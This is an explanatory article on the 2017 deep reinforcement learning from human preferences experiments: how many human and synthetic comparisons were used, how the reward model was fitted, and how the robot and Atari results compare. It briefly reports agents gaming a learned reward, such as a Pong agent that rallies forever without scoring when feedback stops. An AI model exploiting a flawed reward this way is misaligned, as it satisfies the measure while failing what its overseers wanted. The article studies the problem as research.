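# How much human feedback the first deep reinforcement learning from preferences experiments used

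## Training an agent from comparisons of short clips

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a neural network to do a task by asking people which of two short videos of its behavior is better. In June 2017, researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the idea up to modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They trained simulated robots to run and hop, and agents to play Atari games, without giving them a reward or a game score. They reported using only about 700 comparisons for a robot task, 5,500 for a game, and under an hour of a person's time to train a robot to do backflips. The meaning of these figures depends on what counts as a comparison and whether a person answered it.

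### Rewards, and why people cannot supply them directly

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. In the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define a policy as the agent's way of behaving, a mapping from the situation it is in to the action it takes. They define a reward as a single number that the agent receives at each time step, and the agent's sole objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The agent isn't told which action was right. It tries actions, and a training algorithm makes the ones that led to more reward more likely. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

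Somebody has to write down the reward before training can start, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation will often produce behavior that earns a high reward but isn't what anyone wanted. Most people can recognize a scrambled egg, so a person could instead watch the agent and score each moment.

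Watching everything an agent does during training would take a person too long. Each Atari agent in the 2017 experiments trained for 50 million time steps. At 15 steps per second of play, watching a single run at normal speed would take about 926 hours, or 23 forty-hour weeks. The computer finishes the run far sooner, since an Atari emulator can run up to a hundred times faster than the original console. The 2017 method therefore has people judge a small sample of the behavior and trains a second neural network, the reward model, to supply the reward for the rest.

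### Simulated robots and Atari games

The method is meant for tasks without a reward, but the researchers mostly tested it on tasks that already had one, so that they could measure how well it worked. They hid this built-in reward (the true reward) from the agent, trained the agent from comparisons alone, and then scored it with the true reward.

Eight of the tasks used simulated robots in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), which its *Overview* describes as a general-purpose physics engine for robotics, animation and machine learning. A typical robot is Hopper. The *Hopper* page in the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of such tasks, describes it as a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and one foot. The policy applies torques at three hinges to make the figure hop to the right.

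The other seven tasks were Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They run in a test bed that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built on an Atari 2600 emulator and described in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. The agent receives the screen as an image and sends back joystick moves. The reward at each step is typically the change in the game score.

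Christiano and colleagues removed cues that could have revealed the true reward to the agent. They blacked out the score in Atari games, since a network could learn to read it from the screen. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended. In the standard robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over, which reveals something about what the robot is supposed to do. They replaced this early ending with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about like the rest of the reward.

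### The training loop

The policy is random at the start, so people first compare clips of random behavior. This stage supplied a quarter of all comparisons in the robot experiments and 500 comparisons in the Atari experiments. In an example from the instructions for *rl-teacher*, a public implementation of the method, the program records random behavior, uploads pairs of clips to a web page, and waits until a person has labeled 175 pairs. It fits the reward model to those labels before the agent starts learning.

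From then on, three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to each step, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of it. The researchers used A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips out of the behavior that the policy has produced and sends them to a labeler.
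3. The program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

The three processes run at the same time, so the reward changes while the policy is learning from it. The researchers chose their two algorithms partly because that family of methods handles changing rewards well.

The rate of questions fell as training went on. For the robots, the scheduled rate after T frames was proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it halved by the two-millionth frame. The Atari schedule replaced 2,000,000 with 5,000,000 in the formula, so the rate fell to a tenth of its starting value after 45 million frames. With human labelers, the schedule was only approximate because contractors worked at uneven speeds.

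Collecting every label at the start works badly, although it would be simpler. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that an agent keeps reaching new situations after the feedback stops, and the reward model then has to estimate rewards for things nobody has judged. If those estimates are too high, the policy learns to seek out those situations. One Pong agent trained this way learned to hit the ball back and forth forever without winning or losing a point.

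### What the labeler answers

Each comparison showed two clips side by side, lasting 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks and 25 time steps, about 1.7 seconds, for the Atari games. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because they found that people answered much more consistently that way, especially on the robot tasks. They chose clips over single frames because a labeler needs some time to work out what is going on, however short the clip. They settled on roughly the shortest length at which this no longer took up most of the labeler's time.

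Contractors had instructions to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see. The two clips almost never begin from the same situation, so one agent may have more lives left or be on a harder level, but contractors were to ignore such differences. For example, if the left clip shows the agent shooting an enemy ship and the right clip shows an enemy shooting the agent, the left clip is better.

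The labeler can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". A tie means the clips look about equally good, and it counts in the data as half a vote for each. "Can't tell" means the labeler could not follow or evaluate what happened, and the program discards the comparison. The paper uses "queries" and "labels" interchangeably for the same budgets, but a discarded query produces no label, so people may have looked at somewhat more pairs than the reported counts suggest.

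### Fitting the reward model

The labels are about whole clips, while the policy needs a reward at every step. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, for ranking things by pairwise contests, bridges the gap. Chess ratings rest on a similar idea, in that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Here the clips are the players, and a clip's rating is the sum of the rewards that the model predicts for its steps. Write R₁ and R₂ for the two sums. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

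P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the sums, so sums of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. Because the comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, the researchers shifted the model's output to average zero and rescaled it to a fixed spread before passing it to the policy. The timing of rewards within a clip doesn't affect the probability either, so a point scored in the first half second counts as much as one scored in the last.

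Training then adjusts the reward model so that its probabilities agree with the answers people gave. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ ln P(clip 2 preferred) ]

The two μ values record the labeler's answer. They are 1 and 0 for clip 1, 0 and 1 for clip 2, and ½ each for a tie. In the example, choosing clip 1 adds 0.31 to the loss and choosing clip 2 adds 1.31, so an answer that is unlikely under the model changes it much more than a likely one. A tie adds 0.81, but would add only 0.69, the minimum for a tie, if the two sums were equal, so training on ties brings the sums closer together.

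A single label doesn't show which step in a clip led a person to prefer it. But similar moments appear in many clips, and the network has to assign rewards to individual steps so that their sums fit all the labels at once. If people keep preferring clips in which a ship explodes, whatever else the clips contain, the simplest way to fit the labels is to assign the reward to the explosion.

People sometimes choose the wrong clip by mistake, and the plain formula penalizes this too heavily. If the predicted sums are 10 and 0, it gives the first clip a probability of 0.99995, so mistakenly choosing the second adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability for a clip becomes 0.9 times the formula's value, plus 0.05 because half of the random answers choose that clip. In the first example, this only lowers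 the probability from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71. When the sums are 10 and 0, it caps the probability at 0.95, so a mistaken answer adds no more than about 3 to the loss.

The allowance may not help much. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, applied the same correction to the labels instead of the predictions, so that a 1 became 0.95. The gains were marginal on a walking robot with a simulated teacher that makes errors. Later work still uses the core of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train language models from human judgments, treats the Bradley-Terry reward model as canonical, and *PrefMoE* (2026) starts from the 2017 formula and loss, with ties coded as 0.5.

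### Three reward models and the pairs they disagree on

A neural network trained on only a few hundred labels may memorize them. As one safeguard, the researchers trained three reward models instead of one. Each learned from its own random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so some labels appeared more than once and others not at all. For each model, they held out about 37% of the data to check for memorization and adjusted a penalty on large network weights accordingly. They put the three models' outputs on a common scale and averaged them to get the policy's reward.

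The program also used the three networks to choose which clips people saw. It drew ten candidate pairs for every pair it sent to a labeler. Christiano and colleagues specify in the conference version of the paper that these candidates came from the agent's latest behavior. Each network predicted the winner of each pair, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, if the networks gave clip 1 a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning in one pair, and all gave it a 0.7 chance in another, the program would choose the first pair.

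The rule selects pairs on which the three networks' predictions disagree, so that a human's answer might resolve the disagreement. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes this slightly inaccurately as asking about the pairs where the agent is "most uncertain about which is better". If all three networks give a pair even odds, uncertainty about the winner is at its maximum, but the rule doesn't select the pair because the predictions are identical.

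This rule for choosing pairs probably did little to keep the number of labels small in 2017, and it may not have saved any. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* calls the rule a crude approximation and reports that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Several of the same researchers dropped it when they returned to Atari the following year. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports that it did no better than random choice and slowed down updates to the reward model.

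### Synthetic labels

Many of the labels in the 2017 experiments were synthetic, meaning that a program produced them instead of a person. The test tasks had a true reward, so the program could add up the true reward in each clip and choose the clip with the higher total. If the totals were equal, it labeled the pair a tie. Ties were fairly common in games where points come rarely, because both clips had a total of zero, though Christiano and colleagues say that they never made up a large majority of the data. Everything else in the loop stayed the same, and the agent still never received the true reward.

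Synthetic labels are free and immediate, so researchers can repeat a run from several random starting points or test the effect of using more or fewer labels. Repetition matters in reinforcement learning because two runs with identical settings can produce very different results. In the 2017 paper, the synthetic results are averages over five runs for each robot task and three for each game, while each result with human labels comes from a single run. Ibarz and colleagues used synthetic labels for most of their experiments for the same reason.

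Synthetic labels also help locate a failure. If an agent learns well from the true reward but badly from synthetic labels, the fault is in the reward model or the loop. If it learns well from synthetic labels but badly from human ones, the difference must come from the answers or from how and when people gave them. Unlike a person, the program never chooses a clip by accident or loses track of what is happening on the screen. It always chooses a clip worth one point more, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a person would do so only 73% of the time.

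The synthetic labels were error-free only as measured by the built-in reward, so results from them are not an upper limit on what human labelers could achieve. A person can give credit for progress that the built-in reward ignores, such as a robot getting to its feet before it has moved anywhere, and an agent may learn faster from that than from the built-in reward. Behaviors like the backflip had no built-in reward to compute labels from, so the researchers had to answer the comparisons themselves.

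## The simulated robots: 700 human comparisons per task

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots in MuJoCo. For each robot, one agent learned from a person's answers to 700 comparisons. Other agents learned from 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and a baseline agent learned directly from the true reward. The synthetic and baseline results are averages of five runs. The researchers aimed only to come close to the baseline, using far less information about the task.

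### The eight tasks and their labelers

The researchers gave contractors a short written guide to each robot. The last column of this table condenses it.

| Robot | Labeler | Which clip is better |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | contractors | The robot moves further right. If the clips are about equal, the higher robot wins. |
| Walker (two legs) | contractors | Same as Hopper |
| Swimmer | contractors | The robot moves right faster. |
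| Cheetah (two-legged runner) | an author | The robot moves right faster. |
| Ant (four legs) | contractors | The robot stands upright or, failing that, is higher. Speed to the right breaks ties. |
| Reacher (an arm) | an author | The dot on the arm stays closer to a target dot. |
| Pendulum (a pole on a cart) | contractors | The pole points up. |
| Double pendulum (two linked poles on a cart) | contractors | Both poles point up and the cart is near the center. |

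An author labeled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. Contractors who didn't know the robots or the algorithm labeled the other six tasks. The paper's abstract stresses that the preferences came from non-experts, but only the six tasks labeled by contractors support that claim.

According to the guide, Pendulum would produce many ties, because the pole had often fallen in both clips, and many "can't tells", because the cart often left the screen. The gap between pairs viewed and labels collected was therefore probably wider for Pendulum than for the other robots.

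The true rewards in all eight tasks are simple formulas based on distances, positions and velocities, and none is more complicated than a quadratic. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they could have learned the reward in a simpler way if they had cared only about these tasks. Their reward model for the robots was a small network with two layers of 64 units. The 700 labels therefore had to determine a fairly simple function, and 700 may not be the right number for a goal that is harder to express.

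Besides replacing early episode endings with a penalty, the researchers removed the standard penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. A person watching a video can't see torques, so labelers couldn't have taught the agent to keep them small. Because of these changes, scores on the 2017 tasks are not comparable with published scores on the standard versions.

### When the labels arrived

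The first quarter of the labels came from clips of an untrained policy. That quarter was 175 labels out of 700, 350 out of 1,400, and about 88 out of 350.

The rest arrived at a falling rate, and their total after T frames was proportional to ln(1 + T / 2,000,000). In a run of 10 million frames, about 203 of the 525 labels left after the first stage would arrive in the first 2 million frames and about 53 in the last 2 million.

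On Hopper, one contractor departed from this schedule, and Christiano and colleagues attribute the robot's irregular progress to that. They ran Hopper with human labels only once, so they have no run on the normal schedule to compare it with. A replication using the public code, *rl-teacher*, would also have slightly different label timing, because the code lowers the labeling rate exponentially.

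### How close 700 labels came to the true reward

The paper reports the robot results in learning curves and written descriptions, without a table of final scores. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward for all eight robots. Training on a learned reward was less stable and varied more between runs, but its average performance was comparable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, but no robot was trained with that many human comparisons.

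Human labels were typically slightly less effective than synthetic ones. The researchers described them as between half as efficient and equally efficient, depending on the task, with Ant as an exception. Where human labels were half as efficient, a person might have to answer about 1,400 comparisons to match 700 synthetic labels. The claim that 700 labels nearly match the true reward is therefore better supported for synthetic labels than for human ones.

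These efficiency figures are rough, because each human result is a single run and reinforcement learning varies a lot from run to run. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, measured this variation for several algorithms on the standard versions of four of the robots, using five runs for each measurement. TRPO, the algorithm that trained the 2017 robots, had these scores when it learned from the true reward:

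| Robot | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,965 | 2,854 to 3,076 |
| Walker | 3,072 | 2,957 to 3,183 |
| Cheetah | 1,254.5 | 999 to 1,464 |
| Swimmer | 214 | 141 to 287 |

Five runs estimate the average to within about 4% on Hopper and Walker, but on Swimmer the top of the interval is twice the bottom. An agent that scores a quarter above or below the Swimmer baseline might therefore differ from it only by chance. A single run with human labels is even less certain. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) include the 2017 work among earlier evaluations with human feedback that they call "cursory".

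The overall finding is more reliable than any one comparison. If 700 labels had been far too few, some of the eight robots should have failed badly, but none did. The experiment can't show precisely how many synthetic labels one human label is equivalent to.

### Why human labels won on Ant

On Ant, the agent trained with 700 human labels clearly outperformed the agents trained with synthetic ones, probably because of the instructions given to the contractors. They had to prefer the clip in which the robot was standing upright, and to consider speed only when both robots were upright or neither was. Learning to stand makes it easier for an Ant to learn to walk, so these answers rewarded a useful intermediate step. Rewarding steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself is called reward shaping.

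The true reward already included a bonus for staying upright, and the synthetic labels reflected it. But the bonus was one term in a sum, so a fast robot on its side could still score higher than a slow upright one if its extra speed was worth more than the bonus. The contractors' rule always favored the upright robot. Christiano and colleagues say only that the simple hand-written bonus was less useful than the human feedback.

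For Ant, the researchers decided to put uprightness first and wrote that rule into the guide, and the contractors applied it. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI says results of this kind occur because the human shapes the reward better than whoever wrote the built-in one, which gives the contractors too much credit for Ant. A program could have applied the same rule by comparing uprightness and then speed. The researchers report no such run, so nobody knows whether human judgment added anything beyond the rule. The Ant result, which rests on one run, does show that an agent can learn more from the answers to a well-chosen question than from the task's built-in reward.

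### Can synthetic labels beat the reward they come from?

The slight advantage of 1,400 synthetic labels over the true reward is harder to explain. The program computed every label from the same reward that the baseline agent received in full. One of the three NIPS 2017 reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' paper expected synthetic labels to do strictly worse than the reward itself, because they only indicate which of two short stretches earned more reward. The reviewer called the opposite result "highly unexpected", asked for a more rigorous analysis, and wasn't satisfied by the explanation that the learned reward was smoother.

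That explanation is again reward shaping. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may be "slightly better shaped" because the reward model gives positive rewards to all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward. For example, a Hopper that crouches before it leaps isn't moving forward while it crouches, so the true reward for those moments is low. But clips that win comparisons often contain both the crouch and the leap, and the label applies to the whole clip, so the reward model may assign some of the credit to crouching. The policy would then earn reward for crouching before it had discovered the whole leap.

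This answers the reviewer's argument in principle. A reward can contain less information about the task and still be easier to learn from, because an agent with limited training time has to find good behavior as well as recognize it. But this may not explain the actual result. Shaping should help most when reward is rare, and a running robot's true reward already responds to its speed at every step. Shaping could help more with the penalty that replaced early episode endings, since a reward model could learn to penalize the stumble before a fall. The researchers didn't check this by comparing the learned and true rewards moment by moment.

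Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks, and that this might act as a kind of reward shaping when comparisons outperformed the true reward. This could explain the results with human labels but not those with synthetic labels, because the program that generates them only adds up the reward within each clip, without accounting for what might happen next.

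In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues write that the difference may also come from subtle changes in the relative scale of rewards or from their use of entropy regularization, neither of which has to do with how informative the comparisons are.

The scale of the reward can affect training even when it doesn't change which behavior is best. The researchers rescaled the learned reward on the robots to a standard deviation of 1. Henderson and colleagues found that multiplying the reward by a constant could have a large effect, and on Cheetah some very small multipliers stopped the agent from learning. They tested a different algorithm, DDPG, and the effects were inconsistent across robots, so their result shows that the explanation is possible but not that it applies to TRPO.

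Entropy regularization gives the policy a small bonus for varying its actions. TRPO limits how far each update can change the policy and relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring. This limit may not be enough when the reward keeps changing, so Christiano and colleagues added an entropy bonus of 0.01 for every robot except Swimmer, where it was 0.001. They describe the bonus only for agents that learned from the reward model. If the baseline agents trained without it, the two groups differed in training procedure as well as reward, and extra exploration alone might have produced the advantage.

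Chance is a fourth possible explanation. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on Cheetah ten times, changing only the random starting point, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly. The 2017 curves are also averages of five runs, so a slight advantage on any one robot is weak evidence of a real difference. Chance is a weaker explanation if the advantage appears on many robots or if other researchers find it again. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) did find it on Swimmer, using another algorithm, PPO. Training with 1,400 preference labels led to a score of about 300, and training with the true reward led to about 150. But Swimmer scores depend heavily on the training procedure. Henderson and colleagues found that TRPO scored twice as much as PPO on that robot with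 the same true reward, so even a twofold gap doesn't have to come from better shaping.

The authors' reply shows that the result isn't paradoxical, which answers half of the reviewer's complaint, but it doesn't identify the cause. A baseline with the same entropy bonus and a rescaled true reward would have separated shaping from the other two explanations, but neither version of the paper reports one. The question was still open in 2025. *ResponseRank*, published that year, tests a reward model that also learns how strong each preference is. Agents on MuJoCo tasks improved although the model was only slightly more accurate at picking the preferred clip, and its authors again offer better shaping as a hypothesis.

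### Comparisons worked better than exact scores

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the robots, they ran each variant five times with 700 synthetic labels. In one variant, the program gave the exact total true reward for each clip instead of comparing clips, and the reward model learned to predict that total by minimizing the squared error.

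Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than scores on the robots, even though scores show both which clip is better and by how much. They thought this was probably because the size of the rewards varies too much. If the model predicts 90 for a clip worth 100, the squared error is 100. If it predicts 0 for a clip worth 1, the squared error is only 1, although it has missed all of the clip's reward. Training then concentrates on the clips with large totals. With comparisons, the model only has to put the clips in the right order, with suitable margins.

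This result also bears on the reviewer's objection, because it shows the agent learning more from less information in the same experiments. The researchers had chosen comparisons mainly because people scored clips inconsistently. Here a program gave perfectly consistent scores, and the agent still did worse with them than with comparisons, so on these robots comparisons would have been the better choice even if people could score clips without error.

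### Why the clips lasted 1.5 seconds

In another variant, tried only on the robots, the researchers shortened the clips to a single time step. A normal 1.5-second clip contains 15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot. At two clips per comparison, 700 comparisons of normal clips cover 21,000 to 84,000 steps of behavior, while 700 comparisons of single steps cover 1,400. The agents learned much less from single steps, and Christiano and colleagues say they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results.

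More generally, they found that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A longer clip shows more behavior, so one answer constrains the reward model in more situations. However, neighboring frames look almost the same, so each extra one adds little.

The best clip length then depends on which resource is scarce. Very short clips would be best if frames were scarce, and very long ones if questions were. In practice the labeler's time was scarce, and with short clips much of that time goes into working out what the clip shows. Christiano and colleagues report in the conference version that cutting clips below one to two seconds didn't significantly reduce the time per answer in early experiments.

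A half-second clip would therefore have taken about as long to label as a 1.5-second clip and taught the agent less. A ten-second clip would have taught it more per answer, but each extra second would have taken more of the labeler's time and taught the agent less than the one before. The researchers don't report how fast agents learned per hour of labeling at other clip lengths, so 1.5 seconds is a sensible choice for these robots but hasn't been shown to be the best.

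## The Atari games: 5,500 human comparisons per game

The Atari agents used about eight times as many labels as the robots but had more trouble matching agents trained on the true reward. With synthetic labels, they matched or approached an agent trained on the game score in BeamRider, Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. They fell short in Breakout and Space Invaders and scored nothing in Enduro. With human labels, they succeeded in Enduro but failed in Qbert.

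An Atari reward model has more to learn than one for a robot. Its input at each time step is the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Nothing marks which pixels show a ball or an enemy ship. Christiano and colleagues therefore used a network with four convolutional layers, which detect small patterns in an image. They don't explain how they chose 5,500 labels.

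### One human run for each game

For each game, contractors answered 5,500 comparisons during a single run of 50 million time steps. The synthetic results and the true-reward baseline are averages of three runs. Several contractors could work on the same run, each signing up for time slots in a spreadsheet.

The instructions told contractors to play the game for five minutes before labeling anything, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. They also gave a line or two of guidance for each game. In BeamRider, for example, shooting enemy ships was good and getting shot was "very bad". Contractors were to treat a clip as bad if it showed, or might have shown, the agent dying, and as average play if it began after the death. They were also to avoid answering "can't tell" unless truly confused.

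Besides blacking out the score, the researchers hid the count of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The agent received no signal when it lost a life or when a game ended, so play looked like one continuous episode. In every game except Pong, the program that computed synthetic labels subtracted a penalty when a game ended, which the agent had to learn from the labels. The paper's list of standard settings, however, includes ending an episode at each lost life. If that setting applied to the baseline, the baseline agent received information about lost lives that the other agents did not.

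The comparison with the baseline is cleaner in one respect on Atari than in the robot tasks, where the agents that learned from labels had an entropy bonus that the baseline may not have had. On Atari, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 so that they could use the same training settings as for the true reward, including an entropy bonus of 0.01. A difference in score is therefore more likely to come from the reward itself.

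### A mistake in the reported budgets

The paper gives the synthetic budgets for Atari as 350, 700 and 1,400 labels. These figures are almost certainly left over from the robot section, which gives the same budgets in the same wording. Two sentences later, Christiano and colleagues describe results on BeamRider and Pong "with only 3,300 such labels", and they used 5,500 in their tests of variants of the method. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, list its Atari scores under 5,500 and 3,300 labels. The conference version also gives the robot budgets for Atari. Those budgets would imply that 1,400 synthetic labels were enough to master Pong, which the 2017 experiments don't show.

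Christiano and colleagues write that synthetic labels took Breakout to a score of 20, "or 50 with enough labels". The later list gives 20 for both 3,300 and 5,500 labels, so the score of 50 most likely came from a run with more than 5,500 labels.

### Scores with synthetic labels

The 2017 paper presents its Atari results as learning curves, with few numbers in the text. Ibarz and colleagues published rounded scores for six of the seven games. These scores must come from synthetic labels, because the only human budget was 5,500 comparisons and the human-trained Enduro agent scored well above zero. The table compares them with an expert game tester's average scores, taken from existing recordings that Ibarz and colleagues reused to train their own agents. The last column summarizes Christiano and colleagues' verdicts.

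| Game | 3,300 labels | 5,500 labels | Expert tester | Compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 16,204 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | −8 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 74,374 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 89,210 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 38 | Never equal |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 641 | Both had difficulty |

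Pong is the clearest success. A game runs to 21 points and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so an agent that scores 20 wins almost every point. BeamRider also went well. A score of 10,000 is more than halfway between random play (364) and an average human (16,927), according to the score tables in *Agent57* (2020), a paper on a later game-playing agent.

Increasing the number of labels from 3,300 to 5,500 did not change the rounded score on either game, so 5,500 was probably well above the number the agents needed. They may have needed far fewer than 3,300. In the 2018 follow-up, which used a different learning algorithm, agents solved Pong with as few as 1,133 labels.

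In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface before the air runs out. With 5,500 synthetic labels, the agent scored about 1,200, close to the agent trained on the true reward. An average human scores 42,055 according to *Agent57*, and random play scores 68. Both agents therefore played poorly, so nearly matching the baseline meant little here, and the labels can't be the only reason for the low score.

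Ibarz and colleagues traced their own agents' low Seaquest scores to not surfacing. The penalty for ending a game was small, so an agent could stay down and spend the extra time shooting. The 2017 agents trained under the same arrangement and may have had the same problem. Human labelers could have corrected it, since their guide told them not to let the submarine run out of air. OpenAI wrote that agents trained with human feedback learned to "value oxygen" in Seaquest. Its evidence was a bar beside the video that showed how much a human evaluator was predicted to approve. The bar shows what the reward model had learned, but not whether the agent played any better.

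The agent improved a great deal at Breakout and Space Invaders but didn't reach the baseline. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break blocks, random play scores 1.7 and an average human 30.5, so a score of 20 is respectable. In Space Invaders the agent often passed the first level. The 2017 text doesn't give a score for that game, and Ibarz and colleagues left it out because they had no recorded expert play for it.

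The two laboratories' announcements conflict on Breakout. Leike and colleagues named it and Qbert as games on which the method "failed to work at all". A day later, OpenAI presented Breakout as a game in which human-trained agents had learned to anticipate rewards. The first statement can't refer to the synthetic runs, which scored more than ten times as much as random play. It may refer to the run with human labels, which the paper doesn't assess separately. If so, human labels failed on two games, and the paper mentions only one of those failures.

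### Qbert failed with human labels

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colors, and must not jump off the side or run into enemies. The agent trained with 5,500 synthetic labels scored about 13,000, but the one trained with 5,500 human labels never learned to beat the first level.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that short Qbert clips can be confusing and difficult to evaluate. A person has to notice which blocks changed color in 1.7 seconds of video and compare the number with that in the other clip, while a program can compute the label from the exact points earned in each clip.

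Later evidence supports part of this. Ibarz and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true score in Qbert and found that a reward model trained on human labels failed to capture fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a 25-step clip, while a model trained on synthetic labels captured them. Over 1,000 steps, both models' rewards followed the score well. People can therefore supply labels good enough for a usable Qbert reward, even if they sometimes miscount tiles. The 2018 agents had also learned from an expert's recorded games, so the clips people saw in 2018 probably showed much better play than those the 2017 contractors saw.

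Qbert was also the game in which the number of labels mattered most. Going from 3,300 to 5,500 synthetic labels raised its score from 5,000 to 13,000, while the scores for four of the other five games in the table didn't change. If human labels carry somewhat less information than synthetic ones, the loss should lower the score most on Qbert. The failure could also be bad luck, since it was a single run. Christiano and colleagues don't report a second run or a run with longer clips, either of which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. They found longer clips easier to compare on Atari because the clips show more context.

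### Enduro succeeded only with human labels

In the racing game Enduro, the player has to pass other cars. An agent that acts at random almost never passes one, and *Agent57* lists a random score of zero. This is a problem even for an agent that receives the true reward, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the agent has already tried. Christiano and colleagues report that their baseline algorithm had difficulty learning the game for this reason.

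Synthetic labels have the same problem because the program records a tie when neither clip shows the agent gaining a point, even if the car in one clip is speeding toward the traffic and the car in the other is barely moving. The agent never learns that speeding up is better, so it doesn't get close enough to other cars to start passing them. Its score was still zero after 5,500 labels.

According to Christiano and colleagues, human labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing cars. Their answers gave the agent a series of smaller steps to learn, and it outscored the agent trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues describe its results as comparable to those of DQN, another standard algorithm, and Leike and colleagues call them superhuman.

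The Enduro result is better evidence for the value of human judgment than the Ant result. For Ant, the researchers decided that standing upright took priority and wrote this into the instructions. For Enduro, they described the goal only as passing as many cars as possible and not getting passed. They didn't mention speed or getting closer to traffic, and they told contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, but the contractors still gave credit for progress. Of all the results in the paper, Enduro best fits one reviewer's suspicion that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks.

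Agents can learn Enduro from synthetic labels. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with DQN in 2018, their agents scored 1,400 with 3,400 synthetic labels. The 2017 failure therefore came from combining uninformative early labels with an algorithm that rarely passed another car by chance. Human labels and DQN each got around this weakness in exploration. The human result comes from a single run, but the gap between zero and superhuman play is much less likely to be due to chance than the small differences on the robots.

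### Was a human label worth 60% of a synthetic one?

On most of the games, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. They add that human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic ones, so the runs with 5,500 human labels often resembled those with 3,300 synthetic labels. Taken literally, one human label was worth 0.6 of a synthetic label, and people would have to answer about 9,200 comparisons to match 5,500 synthetic ones. That ratio is within the range the researchers gave for the robots, where human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic labels and equally efficient.

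The final scores provide little evidence for the 40% figure. On BeamRider, Pong, Breakout and Enduro, 3,300 and 5,500 synthetic labels led to the same rounded score, so the final scores on these games can't show whether 5,500 human labels were as useful as 3,300 synthetic labels or as 5,500. Qbert and Seaquest are the only games in the table where the two synthetic budgets led to different scores, and on Qbert the human run failed. The learning curves contain more information than the final scores, because an agent with more labels may improve sooner. But with one human run per game, the 40% is best read as a rough description of the curves, not a measured exchange rate between human and synthetic labels.

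Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons why human labels did worse, all of which they left out of the conference version:

- People make mistakes. A contractor may press the wrong key or miss what happened in a clip.
- Contractors who label the same run may disagree with each other. If one of them cares more about staying alive and another about shooting ships, the reward model has to fit both.
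- Contractors work at uneven rates, so too many labels can come from a narrow part of the game.

The third effect could be large. A run took about a day, at roughly 2 million time steps an hour. A contractor who needed four seconds per answer could label 900 pairs in an hour. Near the end of training, the planned rate was about 80 labels an hour, so one busy hour could use up the labels intended for the last nine hours of training. The program drew its candidate pairs from the agent's latest behavior, so all 900 would show the agent playing at about the same skill level. Contractors sometimes had to wait because the server ran out of clips, which would have limited the effect.

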